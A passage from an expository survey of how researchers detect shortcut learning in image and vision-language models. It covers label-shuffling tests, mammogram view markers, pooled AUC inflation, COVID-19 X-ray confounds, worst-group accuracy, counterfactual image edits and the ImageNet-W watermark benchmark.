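The p-value can also change a lot between runs. For the 10-degree rotation, five replications gave an average of 0.048 with a standard deviation of 0.092, compared with 0.008 in the table. The p-value varied more for a small vision transformer, where a 30-degree rotation gave 0.004 in one experiment but an average of 0.64 over five replications. Wadduwage and colleagues suggest that this network was too powerful for the task and learned every grouping almost perfectly, so the true one could not stand out. A much smaller transformer behaved as expected, with p falling from 0.59 without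 rotation to 0.004 at 90 degrees. Random variation may also have contributed, since the first transformer's accuracy at 30 degrees varied by about two percentage points between replications. A high p-value therefore does not show that the images lack the signal.

The main limitation for shortcut testing is that a low p-value does not identify which signal the classifier used. In another experiment, Wadduwage and colleagues divided ten types of clothing into two arbitrary groups and gave one group a red tint. With the strongest tint, the convolutional network was 100% accurate and p was 0.004. The test correctly detected the tint, which they had planted as the signal. But a classifier meant to recognise the clothes would also have passed if it had used the tint instead.

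A scanner could have the same effect. If a laboratory photographed all its resistant strains on one microscope and all the others on another, the true labels would match the microscopes, while most shuffled labels would not. A network that recognised only the microscope would then get a low p-value. Wadduwage and colleagues write that a low p-value indicates "a true, generalizable relationship" between the features and the labels, but this overstates the result. A low p-value is strong evidence that the network did more than recognise individual specimens, but not that it used the biology.

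If researchers had imaged strains of both kinds on each microscope, they could shuffle labels only among strains from the same microscope. Every shuffled dataset would then preserve the link between microscope and label, so a network that used only the microscope would score about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. This test doesn't work if the microscope and the label match perfectly, because all strains from the same microscope then have the same label and shuffling changes nothing.

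### Mammograms without the breast

Removing the intended signal from the input can show how well a network can predict from a particular spurious feature alone. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) removed all breast tissue from mammograms and trained a network to detect cancer from only the view markers. These markers are labels that record which breast the image shows and from what angle.

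They measured performance with the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen exam with cancer higher than a randomly chosen exam without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network that saw only markers reached 0.691 on exams from a US hospital and 0.542 on exams from the UK. In the US training data, 2.6% of images without a marker showed cancer, compared with 1.2% of images with one, so a missing marker was a useful clue.

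This result means that an AUC of 0.69 on the US exams would not be evidence that a model had used breast tissue. The result does not show that a model trained on complete mammograms would use the markers, because breast tissue might be much more predictive. Tsue and colleagues removed the markers from the training images anyway, which is a sensible precaution when the markers have no diagnostic value.

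### How pooling data inflates a score

Even without markers, the model could still use differences between the US and UK exams as a shortcut. Its AUC was 0.838 on the US exams and 0.892 on the UK exams, but 0.945 on the two sets combined. The combined AUC was higher than either separate AUC because cancer was much more common in the UK set (31.4% of exams, compared with 0.9% in the US set) and the model generally gave UK exams higher scores.

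The test data contained 692 exams with cancer, of which 590 came from the UK, and 12,781 without cancer, of which 11,491 came from the US. If someone picks one exam with cancer and one without at random, there is a 77% chance that the first is from the UK and the second is from the US. A model that gave every UK exam the same high score and every US exam the same low score would rank all of those pairs correctly. With ties counted as half, its pooled AUC would be 0.88, although its AUC within each country would be 0.5.

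Tsue and colleagues then changed the training in two steps. They first sampled cancers and non-cancers equally from the two countries. They then also dropped diagnostic exams, which show cancer much more often than routine screening does because patients have them when doctors already suspect a problem.

| Training data | Pooled AUC | US AUC | UK AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.945 | 0.838 | 0.892 |
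| Balanced between countries | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.918 |
| Balanced, screening exams only | 0.905 | 0.882 | 0.919 |

The pooled score fell at each step while the scores within each country rose. Selecting a model by its pooled score would have meant choosing the one that seems worst at finding cancer in each country. The US improvement is uncertain, because the US test set had only 102 cancers and the confidence intervals overlap, but the pooled score was clearly inflated. Reporting each source separately avoids this inflation and takes no extra effort.

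### Classifying images from a few pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) used the network to choose what to remove, whereas people made that choice in the mammography study. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and ships. For each photograph, they repeatedly masked the pixel that mattered least to the network's confidence in its answer, until only 5% of the pixels were left. The remaining pixels looked like meaningless specks, and four people who tried to classify them were right 19% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

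The networks performed about as well on the specks as on the full images. One of them was 95.2% accurate on full images and 94.8% on the specks, and was on average slightly more confident about the specks. Its accuracy fell to 10% on a random 5% of pixels.

A second network with the same design was only 25.8% accurate on pixels selected using the first, so the search may have found only quirks of one trained network. Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the selected pixels alone, and these reached about 95% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. They concluded that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns that hold across the dataset.

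This conclusion needs some caution because the search kept whichever pixels supported the first network's answer, which was usually correct. The choice of pixels could therefore reveal the answer to a new network, even if their colours alone would not. Random pixels do not have this problem, and networks trained and tested on a random 5% of pixels were right 50% to 54% of the time. Scattered colours therefore carry a lot of information about the label, but much less than one would infer from the 95%.

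Carter and colleagues found similar patterns in ImageNet. A network trained on a selected 10% of each image's pixels was 71.4% accurate on test images reduced in the same way, compared with about 77% for a network that used full images. For a photograph of a pizza, the pixels that were enough for a confident answer were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. The network could therefore classify the photograph without the pizza, but it may still have used the pizza when given the whole photograph.

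### Medical questions with the image withheld

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, can answer a question from its text alone. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested this on quizzes from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question has a short patient description, one or more images and several possible answers. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions.

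Some of that is legitimate, since a good doctor can often guess a diagnosis from a description. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% of these right without it, compared with 20% for guessing. When they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. This suggests that GPT-5 had been using the original set of options to help find the answer, perhaps because it had seen the questions during training.

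Newer models also score well without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six general and medical benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and they often described the missing image in detail. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller loss for a group of open models on six medical datasets. *OpenMedReason* (2026) reports larger losses on a benchmark intended to require the image.

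| Source | Questions | Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | NEJM | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Gu and colleagues | 175 NEJM questions that need the image | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Asadi and colleagues | MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| *OpenMedReason* | Its own benchmark | Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0% | 54.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Six medical datasets | Average of 13 open-model configurations | 62.6% | 54.0% |

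The share of accuracy that a model keeps can be misleading because it includes lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question, GPT-5.1 kept 67% of its accuracy without images. That share drops to about 52% after subtracting the 20 percentage points expected from guessing from its accuracy both with and without images.

The wording of the prompt also affects the baseline. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse when told the image was missing and asked to guess than when asked the question as if the image were there. Researchers who ask for a guess may therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

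A model trained on the text alone gives a stricter baseline. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, which cannot process images, on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on this benchmark is therefore very weak evidence that a model can read X-rays. But the small model learned the benchmark's patterns from over half a million training questions, so its success does not show that the other models used the same patterns.

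One response is to delete the questions that models can answer without images. Asadi and colleagues did this for three benchmarks, removing any question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, and about a quarter of the questions remained. Lucky guesses could account for many of the removals, because if three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them will be right on 49% of the questions. Wang and colleagues also built a filtered set, on which text-only accuracy was 5.2%. This is well below chance, probably because the filtering removed lucky guesses along with questions that were too easy.

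### Answering without the image and ignoring it

A model that can answer without the image may still use it when it is available. Similarly, someone who could guess a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms might still change their mind after seeing the X-ray. Both Asadi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues say that their results do not show that models never use images.

For 40 NEJM questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they saw as a sign of brittleness. But a model that ignored the images would have kept its original answers, and at most 17% of those could have been correct after the swap. GPT-5 must therefore have used the image on at least a third of the questions.

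In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the patient had pneumonia. They then removed the X-ray, or swapped it for another patient's, while keeping the question the same.

Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, kept 64% of its correct answers when it received no image, but its answers still depended partly on the medical content of the X-rays. It changed 48% of its correct answers when a new X-ray made the opposite answer correct, compared with 26% when the new X-ray left the correct answer unchanged. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, ignored the image. It answered "yes" to every question it answered, whichever X-ray it received.

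Removal can also make a model seem more dependent on the image than it is. Without an image, Gemma-4-26B refused to answer any question about whether a finding was present, so a removal test would have given it an accuracy of zero. But when the X-ray was replaced with one that called for the opposite answer, the model repeated 46% of its originally correct answers. It may have misread the new X-ray in some of these cases and relied on the question in others. In the study by Gu and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without images, mainly because it often refused to answer. Lotfinia and colleagues explain that a removal test depends on what a model does without an image, which may be quite different from what it does with one.

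Removing the whole image also removes any spurious features in it. The accuracy of a model that relied on a hospital's marker instead of the lungs would still fall, because the marker would be gone too. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, found a similar problem in nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. None of the models reported a lesion or other finding on a blank image, but when the researchers erased only the lesion and left its surroundings in place, the models still reported it in 41% to 62% of cases.

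## Tests on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label

Researchers can choose test data in which the cue no longer predicts the label, rather than remove parts of an image. *External validation* tests a model on data from a source that supplied none of its training images, such as another hospital. *Group-wise testing* measures accuracy separately for each combination of label and cue, called a group.

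### Worst-group accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues compare models by their accuracy on the worst group. If group g contains n_g test images, then:

Acc_g = (number of images in g that the model classifies correctly) / n_g

Worst-group accuracy = the smallest Acc_g over all groups g

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest expected accuracy that any mix of these groups could produce. If a share q_g of future images comes from each group g, the expected accuracy is the sum of q_g × Acc_g. This is a weighted average, so it cannot be lower than the smallest value being averaged.

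Models with similar average accuracy can differ widely in worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a Waterbirds network with a strong penalty on large weights, its average accuracy was 95.7%, 1.6 points below that of the ordinary network. Its worst-group accuracy was 21.3%, compared with 60.0% for the ordinary network.

Later training methods do much better. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% with the same type of network and 93.6% with a vision transformer. These scores are good evidence that the networks rely much less on the background, but they cover only predefined groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a small Waterbirds group, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped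 notably.

### COVID-19 networks at new hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these teams had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this setup to find out what such networks learn.

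All 312 COVID-19-positive images in Dataset I came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of pictures from scientific publications and websites. Nearly all the negative images came from ChestX-ray14, which contains 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. A rule that identified only the source would have an AUC above 0.999 on these data. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek explains that such "worst-case confounding" lets a network recognise datasets without learning anything about the disease. Techniques that weaken milder associations don't work when the association is perfect.

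In Dataset II, each label came from a separate collection, and the two collections covered different periods. The 96,270 negative images came from one hospital in Valencia, and the 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals in the regional system. The dataset seemed cleaner because both collections came from the same region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both:

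| Training data | AUC on held-out images from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Dataset II | 0.992 | 0.76 |

Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the networks lost 60% and 47% of their advantage over guessing, and the supposedly cleaner dataset was only slightly better.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks did not have a smaller gap. The labels differed in meaning between the datasets. Images in publications probably show visible signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs. When the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the external AUC was 0.74, still far below the internal score.

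### What the networks used

Heatmaps, which score how much each pixel contributed to the output, sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the sources. Other highlighted areas were the edges of the picture, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and arrows that appeared only in the GitHub images. Radiologists do not routinely use these areas to assess COVID-19.

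To test the markers directly, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. As controls, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They did a similar experiment with the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive images. The table converts their results from log odds to probabilities.

| Edit | Predicted probability of COVID-19 before | After | Random patches with a larger effect |
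|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | 0.0001% | 49.8% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders in a negative image move to the top corners | 0.001% | 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |

The marker alone raised the predicted probability for the negative image from about one in a million to almost 50%. None of the three edits moved the probability across 50%, so a researcher who looked only at the predicted label would have missed all of these effects. The random patches rule out that any edit of that size would have had the same effect. These results don't show how much of the overall AUC came from markers, because they describe individual images.

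The classifiers may also have learned some signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The generative networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs as well as the markers and image borders, and the classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label.

### Shortcuts that also work elsewhere

An external AUC of 0.70 is well above chance, but shortcuts could also account for some of that performance. DeGrave and colleagues trained other networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and these networks had AUCs of at least 0.949 on the dataset they were not trained on. If such a property correlates with COVID-19 in both datasets, a network can use it in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external testing alone may not be enough to detect a bad model.

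The data suggest, however, that only some of these links hold in both datasets. In Dataset II, 58% of images from the positive source were front-to-back views, compared with 5% from the negative source. In Dataset I, these views were less common in the positive source (26%) than in the negative source (40%). A network that learned from Dataset II to treat this view as a sign of COVID-19 would therefore tend to do worse on Dataset I. The share of women was about 8 percentage points lower in the positive source in both datasets, so sex could help in both, but a rule based only on sex would have an AUC of about 0.54.

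The patient's position is a stronger candidate, because DeGrave and colleagues found a similar difference in position between positive and negative images in both datasets. They infer that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the performance on external data came from positioning.

A COVID-19 model can also pass an external test. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later images from the training source and 0.79 to 0.82 on three external datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used "shortcut detectives", networks that look for a particular cue, and found no sharpness or contrast shortcuts in datasets with the same names as these. It found both in COVIDx, a widely available dataset assembled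 by computer scientists. This provides some reassurance, because sharpness and contrast can't explain the external scores if they don't correlate with the label in the external data.

An external test would probably not reveal a shortcut based on age, since the link between age and illness holds at many hospitals. DeGrave points out in the Allen School article that a system might detect that someone is elderly and predict that they are more likely to be ill. He says this shortcut is "not wrong per se", but a doctor would expect the finding to come from the lungs.

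### Other reasons for a fall in accuracy

Accuracy can fall at a new hospital even if the model uses no shortcut. Suppose a model recognises 60% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones at every hospital. Its accuracy is 91.5% at a hospital where 10% of patients are sick and 77.5% at one where half of them are. AUC does not depend on the disease rate, but it can fall if the new hospital has blurrier scans or milder cases.

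Labels can also be hard to match. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) trained two networks to recognise 14 findings on X-rays from a US hospital, then tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. Only 12 findings could be matched across the three sets of labels. Even where the names match, radiologists may differ on what counts as abnormal.

The size of a fall also depends on the comparison. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports on a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. Its AUC fell from 0.931 on held-out images from the two combined to 0.815 on images from Indiana. But its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so it ranked patients in Indiana at least as well as it ranked patients within either training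 hospital. Pooling had inflated the combined score, as it did for the mammograms. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images.

A network trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.802 on images from that hospital and 0.717 on NIH images. Much of this 0.085 drop may reflect harder images or noisier labels at NIH, since a network trained on NIH images scored only 0.750 there. The NIH network scored 0.695 on Mount Sinai images, which is 0.055 below its NIH score but 0.107 below the score of the network trained on Mount Sinai images.

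A locally trained network is a useful benchmark only if it doesn't depend on local shortcuts. In the COVID-19 study, networks trained on Dataset II had an AUC of 0.992 on that dataset, but this doesn't show that its X-rays were easy to diagnose, since the images for each label came from a different collection. Radiologists' accuracy on the same images would be a better guide to how hard they are to diagnose.

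### From correlation to failure

In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) distinguishes three things people often conflate: a spurious feature predicts the label in training, the model adopts the shortcut rule, and the model fails on new data. Li uses a classifier simple enough to solve exactly.

The label Y, the core feature Z and the spurious feature S each equal +1 or −1. Z matches Y with probability (1 + γ)/2 in every source of data, such as a hospital. S matches Y with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ can differ between sources. The average value of ρ in training is ρ_train, and its value in the new source is ρ_test.

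The classifier gives each feature a weight and predicts the sign of w_Z Z + w_S S. When the features point to different labels, the one with the larger weight determines the prediction. Training fits the weights by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights.

Li's first theorem covers a core feature that predicts the label perfectly (γ = 1). A spurious feature that is helpful but imperfect in training gets a positive weight, but always a smaller one than the core feature's. The classifier therefore makes no errors on any source, even one where the spurious correlation is reversed. The spurious feature changes the classifier's score but never its predicted label, as y did in the example z = x + 0.3xy.

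The second theorem covers a core feature that is sometimes wrong. If ρ_train is greater than γ, the spurious feature gets the larger weight and determines every answer. On a new source, the classifier's error rate exceeds that of a rule using only the core feature by (γ − ρ_test)/2. The classifier therefore does worse than that rule only if ρ_test is below γ, and worse than guessing only if ρ_test is below zero.

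In Li's numerical case, γ is 0.55 and ρ_train is 0.80. The resulting accuracies are:

| Source | ρ | Core rule | Shortcut rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.80 | 77.5% | 90% |
| First new source | 0.70 | 77.5% | 85% |
| Second new source | −0.30 | 77.5% | 35% |

The trained classifier follows the shortcut rule in all three rows. On the first new source, it loses only 5 points and outperforms a classifier that uses the core feature, so only the second source reveals the problem. More training data of the same kind would not help. If a learner picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer training errors, Li's bound implies that it picks the shortcut with at least 99% probability after 600 examples.

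The condition that ρ_train must exceed γ probably does not hold for image networks. In this simple classifier, both features are equally easy to use, so it uses the more reliable one. Hermann and colleagues found that real networks can use a less reliable feature instead if it is easier to extract. But the example still shows that a model can perform well on a new source while relying completely on a shortcut.

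### Crossing the cue and the task

A more severe test pairs the cue with the wrong answer. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) ran this test on vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. In one simulated experiment, the robot had to put a block on the left or right. During training, the background was always brown for the left task and white for the right task, so a model could ignore the instruction and still succeed. The researchers then swapped the backgrounds for testing.

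They measured how often the robot did what the instruction asked, and also the *shortcut rate*, the percentage of crossed trials in which it attempted the task that matched the cue instead. Both rates can be low, because a robot can fail without properly attempting either task.

| Experiment and cue | Model | Success with training pairs | Success with crossed pairs | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
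| Simulated bowls, camera angle | π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| Simulated bowls, camera angle | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Simulated block, background | π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Simulated block, background | SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| Real cup, cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Real cup, cup colour and background | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Success rates showed similar failures for π0 and SmolVLA in the simulated experiments, but shortcut rates showed that π0 almost always followed the cue to the wrong task, while SmolVLA never did. The cue still affected SmolVLA, whose success dropped when the pairing changed, but SmolVLA did not use it as a substitute for the instruction. Both models trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine which rule a model learned.

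In Waterbirds, the predicted labels cannot show whether the background caused a mistake. A waterbird on land can only be classified as "waterbird" or "landbird", so every mistake matches the background, whatever its cause. A third type of bird with its own typical background would help, because a classifier that followed the background would choose the wrong label that matches it more often than the other wrong label.

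Gerigk and colleagues also tried a training method that discourages a model from identifying the task through its visual features. In the bowl experiment, it reduced π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised success on crossed pairs to 48%. Simple readouts could still recover the task from the visual features, so π0 still represented the cue even when it no longer followed the shortcut.

Test results also depend on whether the images contain the cue. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained networks on medical images with artificial cues that matched the label perfectly. One test set kept the cues but spread them equally across the labels, and another had no cues. All the networks did significantly better on the set without cues. An absent cue cannot lead a network to the wrong label, so a test set without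 cues can make a network that relies on a shortcut look better than it is.

### When the mismatched groups are small

The images that expose a shortcut are often rare for the same reason that the shortcut works. Suppose a validation set has the same size and mix as the Waterbirds training data, with only 56 waterbirds on land, and that a classifier gets 34 of them right. Its accuracy on that group is p = 34/56 = 60.7%. An approximate 95% confidence interval is:

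p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.607 ± 1.96 × √(0.607 × 0.393/56) = 0.607 ± 0.128

The interval runs from 47.9% to 73.5%, so the result would be compatible with accuracy on this group anywhere from chance to almost three quarters. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 percentage points would take about 370 waterbirds on land, and researchers would need to collect about 32,000 images at the same mix to find that many. Waterbirds avoids this problem because its images are composites, with birds pasted onto chosen backgrounds.

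The lowest measured accuracy among several groups tends to underestimate the lowest true accuracy. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups, and each group has 56 test images. The lowest of the four measured accuracies will be about 74% or 75% on average, just by chance. With more groups, the expected minimum is even lower. Researchers should therefore report each group's size and a confidence interval for its accuracy alongside the minimum.

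The robot experiments have the same problem. Gerigk and colleagues ran 20 trials of each configuration on the real robot, which gives 40 crossed trials per condition. The shortcut rate of 17.5% is therefore 7 trials, with an approximate interval of 6% to 29%. Even zero shortcuts in 40 trials leaves some doubt, because a robot with a true shortcut rate of 7% would produce that result about 5% of the time.

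These intervals describe one trained model, and another training run may behave differently. In the simulated bowl experiment, SmolVLA-V1 had an average shortcut rate of 45% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. More trials with one of these models would estimate that model's rate more precisely, but would not show how much the rate varies between runs.

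## Tests that edit the image

Photographs of waterbirds on land are rare, but researchers can make as many as they need by replacing the water in existing photographs with land. Each result is a *counterfactual image*, a copy in which only one chosen property differs. Researchers can use these images to test a model's invariance to a spurious feature or its sensitivity to a core feature. Comparing the model's predictions for each copy and its original also reveals changes that would cancel out in a group's accuracy.

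### Measuring the effect of an edit

Let s(x) be the score that a model gives to the original image's correct label, such as its predicted probability. For n images x₁ to xₙ and their edited copies x₁′ to xₙ′:

Mean effect = (1/n) × Σ [s(xᵢ) − s(xᵢ′)]

Flip rate = (number of images for which the predicted label changes) / n

Increases and decreases cancel out in the mean effect. The flip rate counts changes in both directions but misses any that leave the label the same.

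Neither number measures reliance by itself, because editing leaves traces such as cut edges and odd lighting. Researchers therefore compare the result with that of a control edit. Suppose they test two classifiers on 200 photographs of gulls on water. They cut out each gull and paste it onto land. As a control, they paste it onto a different stretch of water.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
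| Flip rate, gull moved to land | 18% (36 images) | 18% (36 images) |
| Flip rate, gull moved to other water | 16% (32 images) | 3% (6 images) |
| Mean effect, gull moved to land | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Mean effect, gull moved to other water | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Both classifiers seem to rely on the background equally if the control is left out. The control shows that the move to land accounts for about 15 percentage points of B's flip rate but only 2 points of A's, and that most of A's errors come from the pasting.

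The 2 points could also be chance. Suppose 16 of the images flip under both edits for classifier A, which leaves 20 that flip only on land and 16 that flip only on other water. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

(20 − 16)/200 ± 1.96 × √(20 + 16 − (20 − 16)²/200) / 200 = 0.02 ± 0.059

The range is −4 to +8 points. Classifier A hasn't clearly passed either, because pasting alone changes 16% of the answers, which could easily mask an effect of a few points.

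Sensitivity tests need controls too. Suppose replacing a gull with a warbler changes the label in 80% of images. This suggests that the classifier uses the bird only if replacing the gull with another gull changes the label much less often. If that control changes the label in 75% of images, the classifier is mostly responding to the edit itself. DeGrave and colleagues followed the same logic when they compared swapping laterality markers with swapping random patches.

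### Pasted backgrounds and added noise

Pasting is the crudest edit, but easy to control. ImageNet-9, a benchmark made from ImageNet photographs, has one version in which each object is pasted onto a background from another picture of the same class, and another in which the background comes from a random class. Both contain pasted objects, so the first serves as a control for the second. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, was 5.2 percentage points less accurate with random-class backgrounds than with same-class ones.

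Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, left the background in place and added noise to it. They had workers outline the object in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs from ten classes, such as birds, cats and ships. Let x be the image, n random noise, and m a mask that equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. They made two copies of each test image:

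Noisy object = clip(x + n × m)

Noisy background = clip(x + n × (1 − m))

Clipping keeps every pixel within the permitted range. About 5,000 test images, seven noise levels and ten random draws at each level gave about 350,000 trials per model.

They then compared the accuracy with a noisy object, a_fg, and the accuracy with a noisy background, a_bg. If ā is the average of the two, *relative foreground sensitivity* is:

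RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so RFS runs from −1 to 1. A model that is 80% accurate with noisy backgrounds and 60% accurate with noisy objects has an RFS of 0.20/0.60, or 0.33.

On average, noise on the object did more damage than noise on the background, as expected if the models rely on the object. But for ships and birds, noise on the background often did more damage. Models trained adversarially, to resist tiny malicious changes in an image, had the lowest RFS of any group. This surprised Moayeri and colleagues, because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to being easier to fool. Heatmaps would not have revealed these differences, because they overlapped with the object to a similar degree for all the models.

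Moayeri and colleagues also replaced the whole background with grey. They then trained a new final layer on the grey-background images, and this layer reached high accuracy only when the underlying network was a vision transformer. Either the other networks had never represented the object well, or the grey area disrupted their representation of it even though the object was still fully visible. The lost accuracy would fairly measure reliance on the background only in the first case.

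### Blanked regions and dropped tokens

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out part of an image often pushes a network's predictions towards unrelated classes and hinders its use of the parts that remain, an effect they call *missingness bias*. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces one of their examples, in which a network labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle after the researchers masked random squares of the picture. The label makes some sense given the pattern of squares, but it is not evidence of which parts of the flatworm the network normally uses.

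A typical vision transformer divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 squares and converts each into a *token*, a list of numbers. It can process any number of tokens, so researchers can leave some out instead of painting over pixels. Jain and colleagues found that leaving out tokens substantially reduces missingness bias.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* turns this into a test. The researchers drop one token at a time and record its influence, z_k = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ, where ŷ is the model's confidence in the correct class and ŷ₋ₖ is its confidence without token k. They then compare the tokens inside and outside a box that annotators have drawn around the object:

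M-TSI = (largest z_k outside the box) / (largest z_k inside the box)

If the most influential token outside the box changes the model's confidence by 0.10 and the most influential one inside changes it by 0.05, the index is 2. A second index, A-TSI, uses averages instead of maximums.

The researchers applied this to three transformers with the same design but different training. On 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly, the mean M-TSI was 0.64 for the transformer trained on labels in the ordinary way, 0.35 for the one trained with DINO, and 0.68 for the one trained with MAE. DINO and MAE initially train without labels. On photographs that at least one transformer misclassified, the means were between 0.83 and 0.94. Some of the highest scores came from watermarks.

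A high score doesn't always indicate a shortcut. "Space bar" was among the three highest-scoring classes for every model, but a photograph of a space bar looks almost the same as one of a typewriter keyboard, and the neighbouring keys lie outside the box. The index is also a ratio, so it can be large when both influences are tiny. Dropping one token at a time can miss a cue that covers several tokens, because the rest of the cue remains.

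### The watermark on cartons

Adding a cue avoids having to decide what should replace a removed one. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has one. To test whether models use the watermark, Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W by putting a similar transparent watermark, which reads "shortcut" in Chinese, on every validation image.

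ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average drop across all the models tested was 10.7 points, and the table shows a selection of these models. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with the name of each class.

| Model | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy | Change in accuracy on cartons | Change in average probability of "carton" |
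|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points | +7.56 points |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | 75.9% | −8.7 points | +34 points | +1.20 points |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 76.5% | −4.4 points | +12 points | +0.01 points |
| MAE (ViT-H/14) | 86.9% | −3.5 points | +30 points | +0.43 points |
| SWAG (ViT-H/14, fine-tuned) | 88.5% | −3.1 points | +18 points | +0.35 points |

The drop in overall accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on the watermark. CLIP's accuracy fell 4.4 points, but the average probability it assigned to "carton" barely changed, so very few of its new errors can have come from mistaking other objects for cartons. The watermark also covers the middle of the picture, where the object usually is, and that alone could cause errors.

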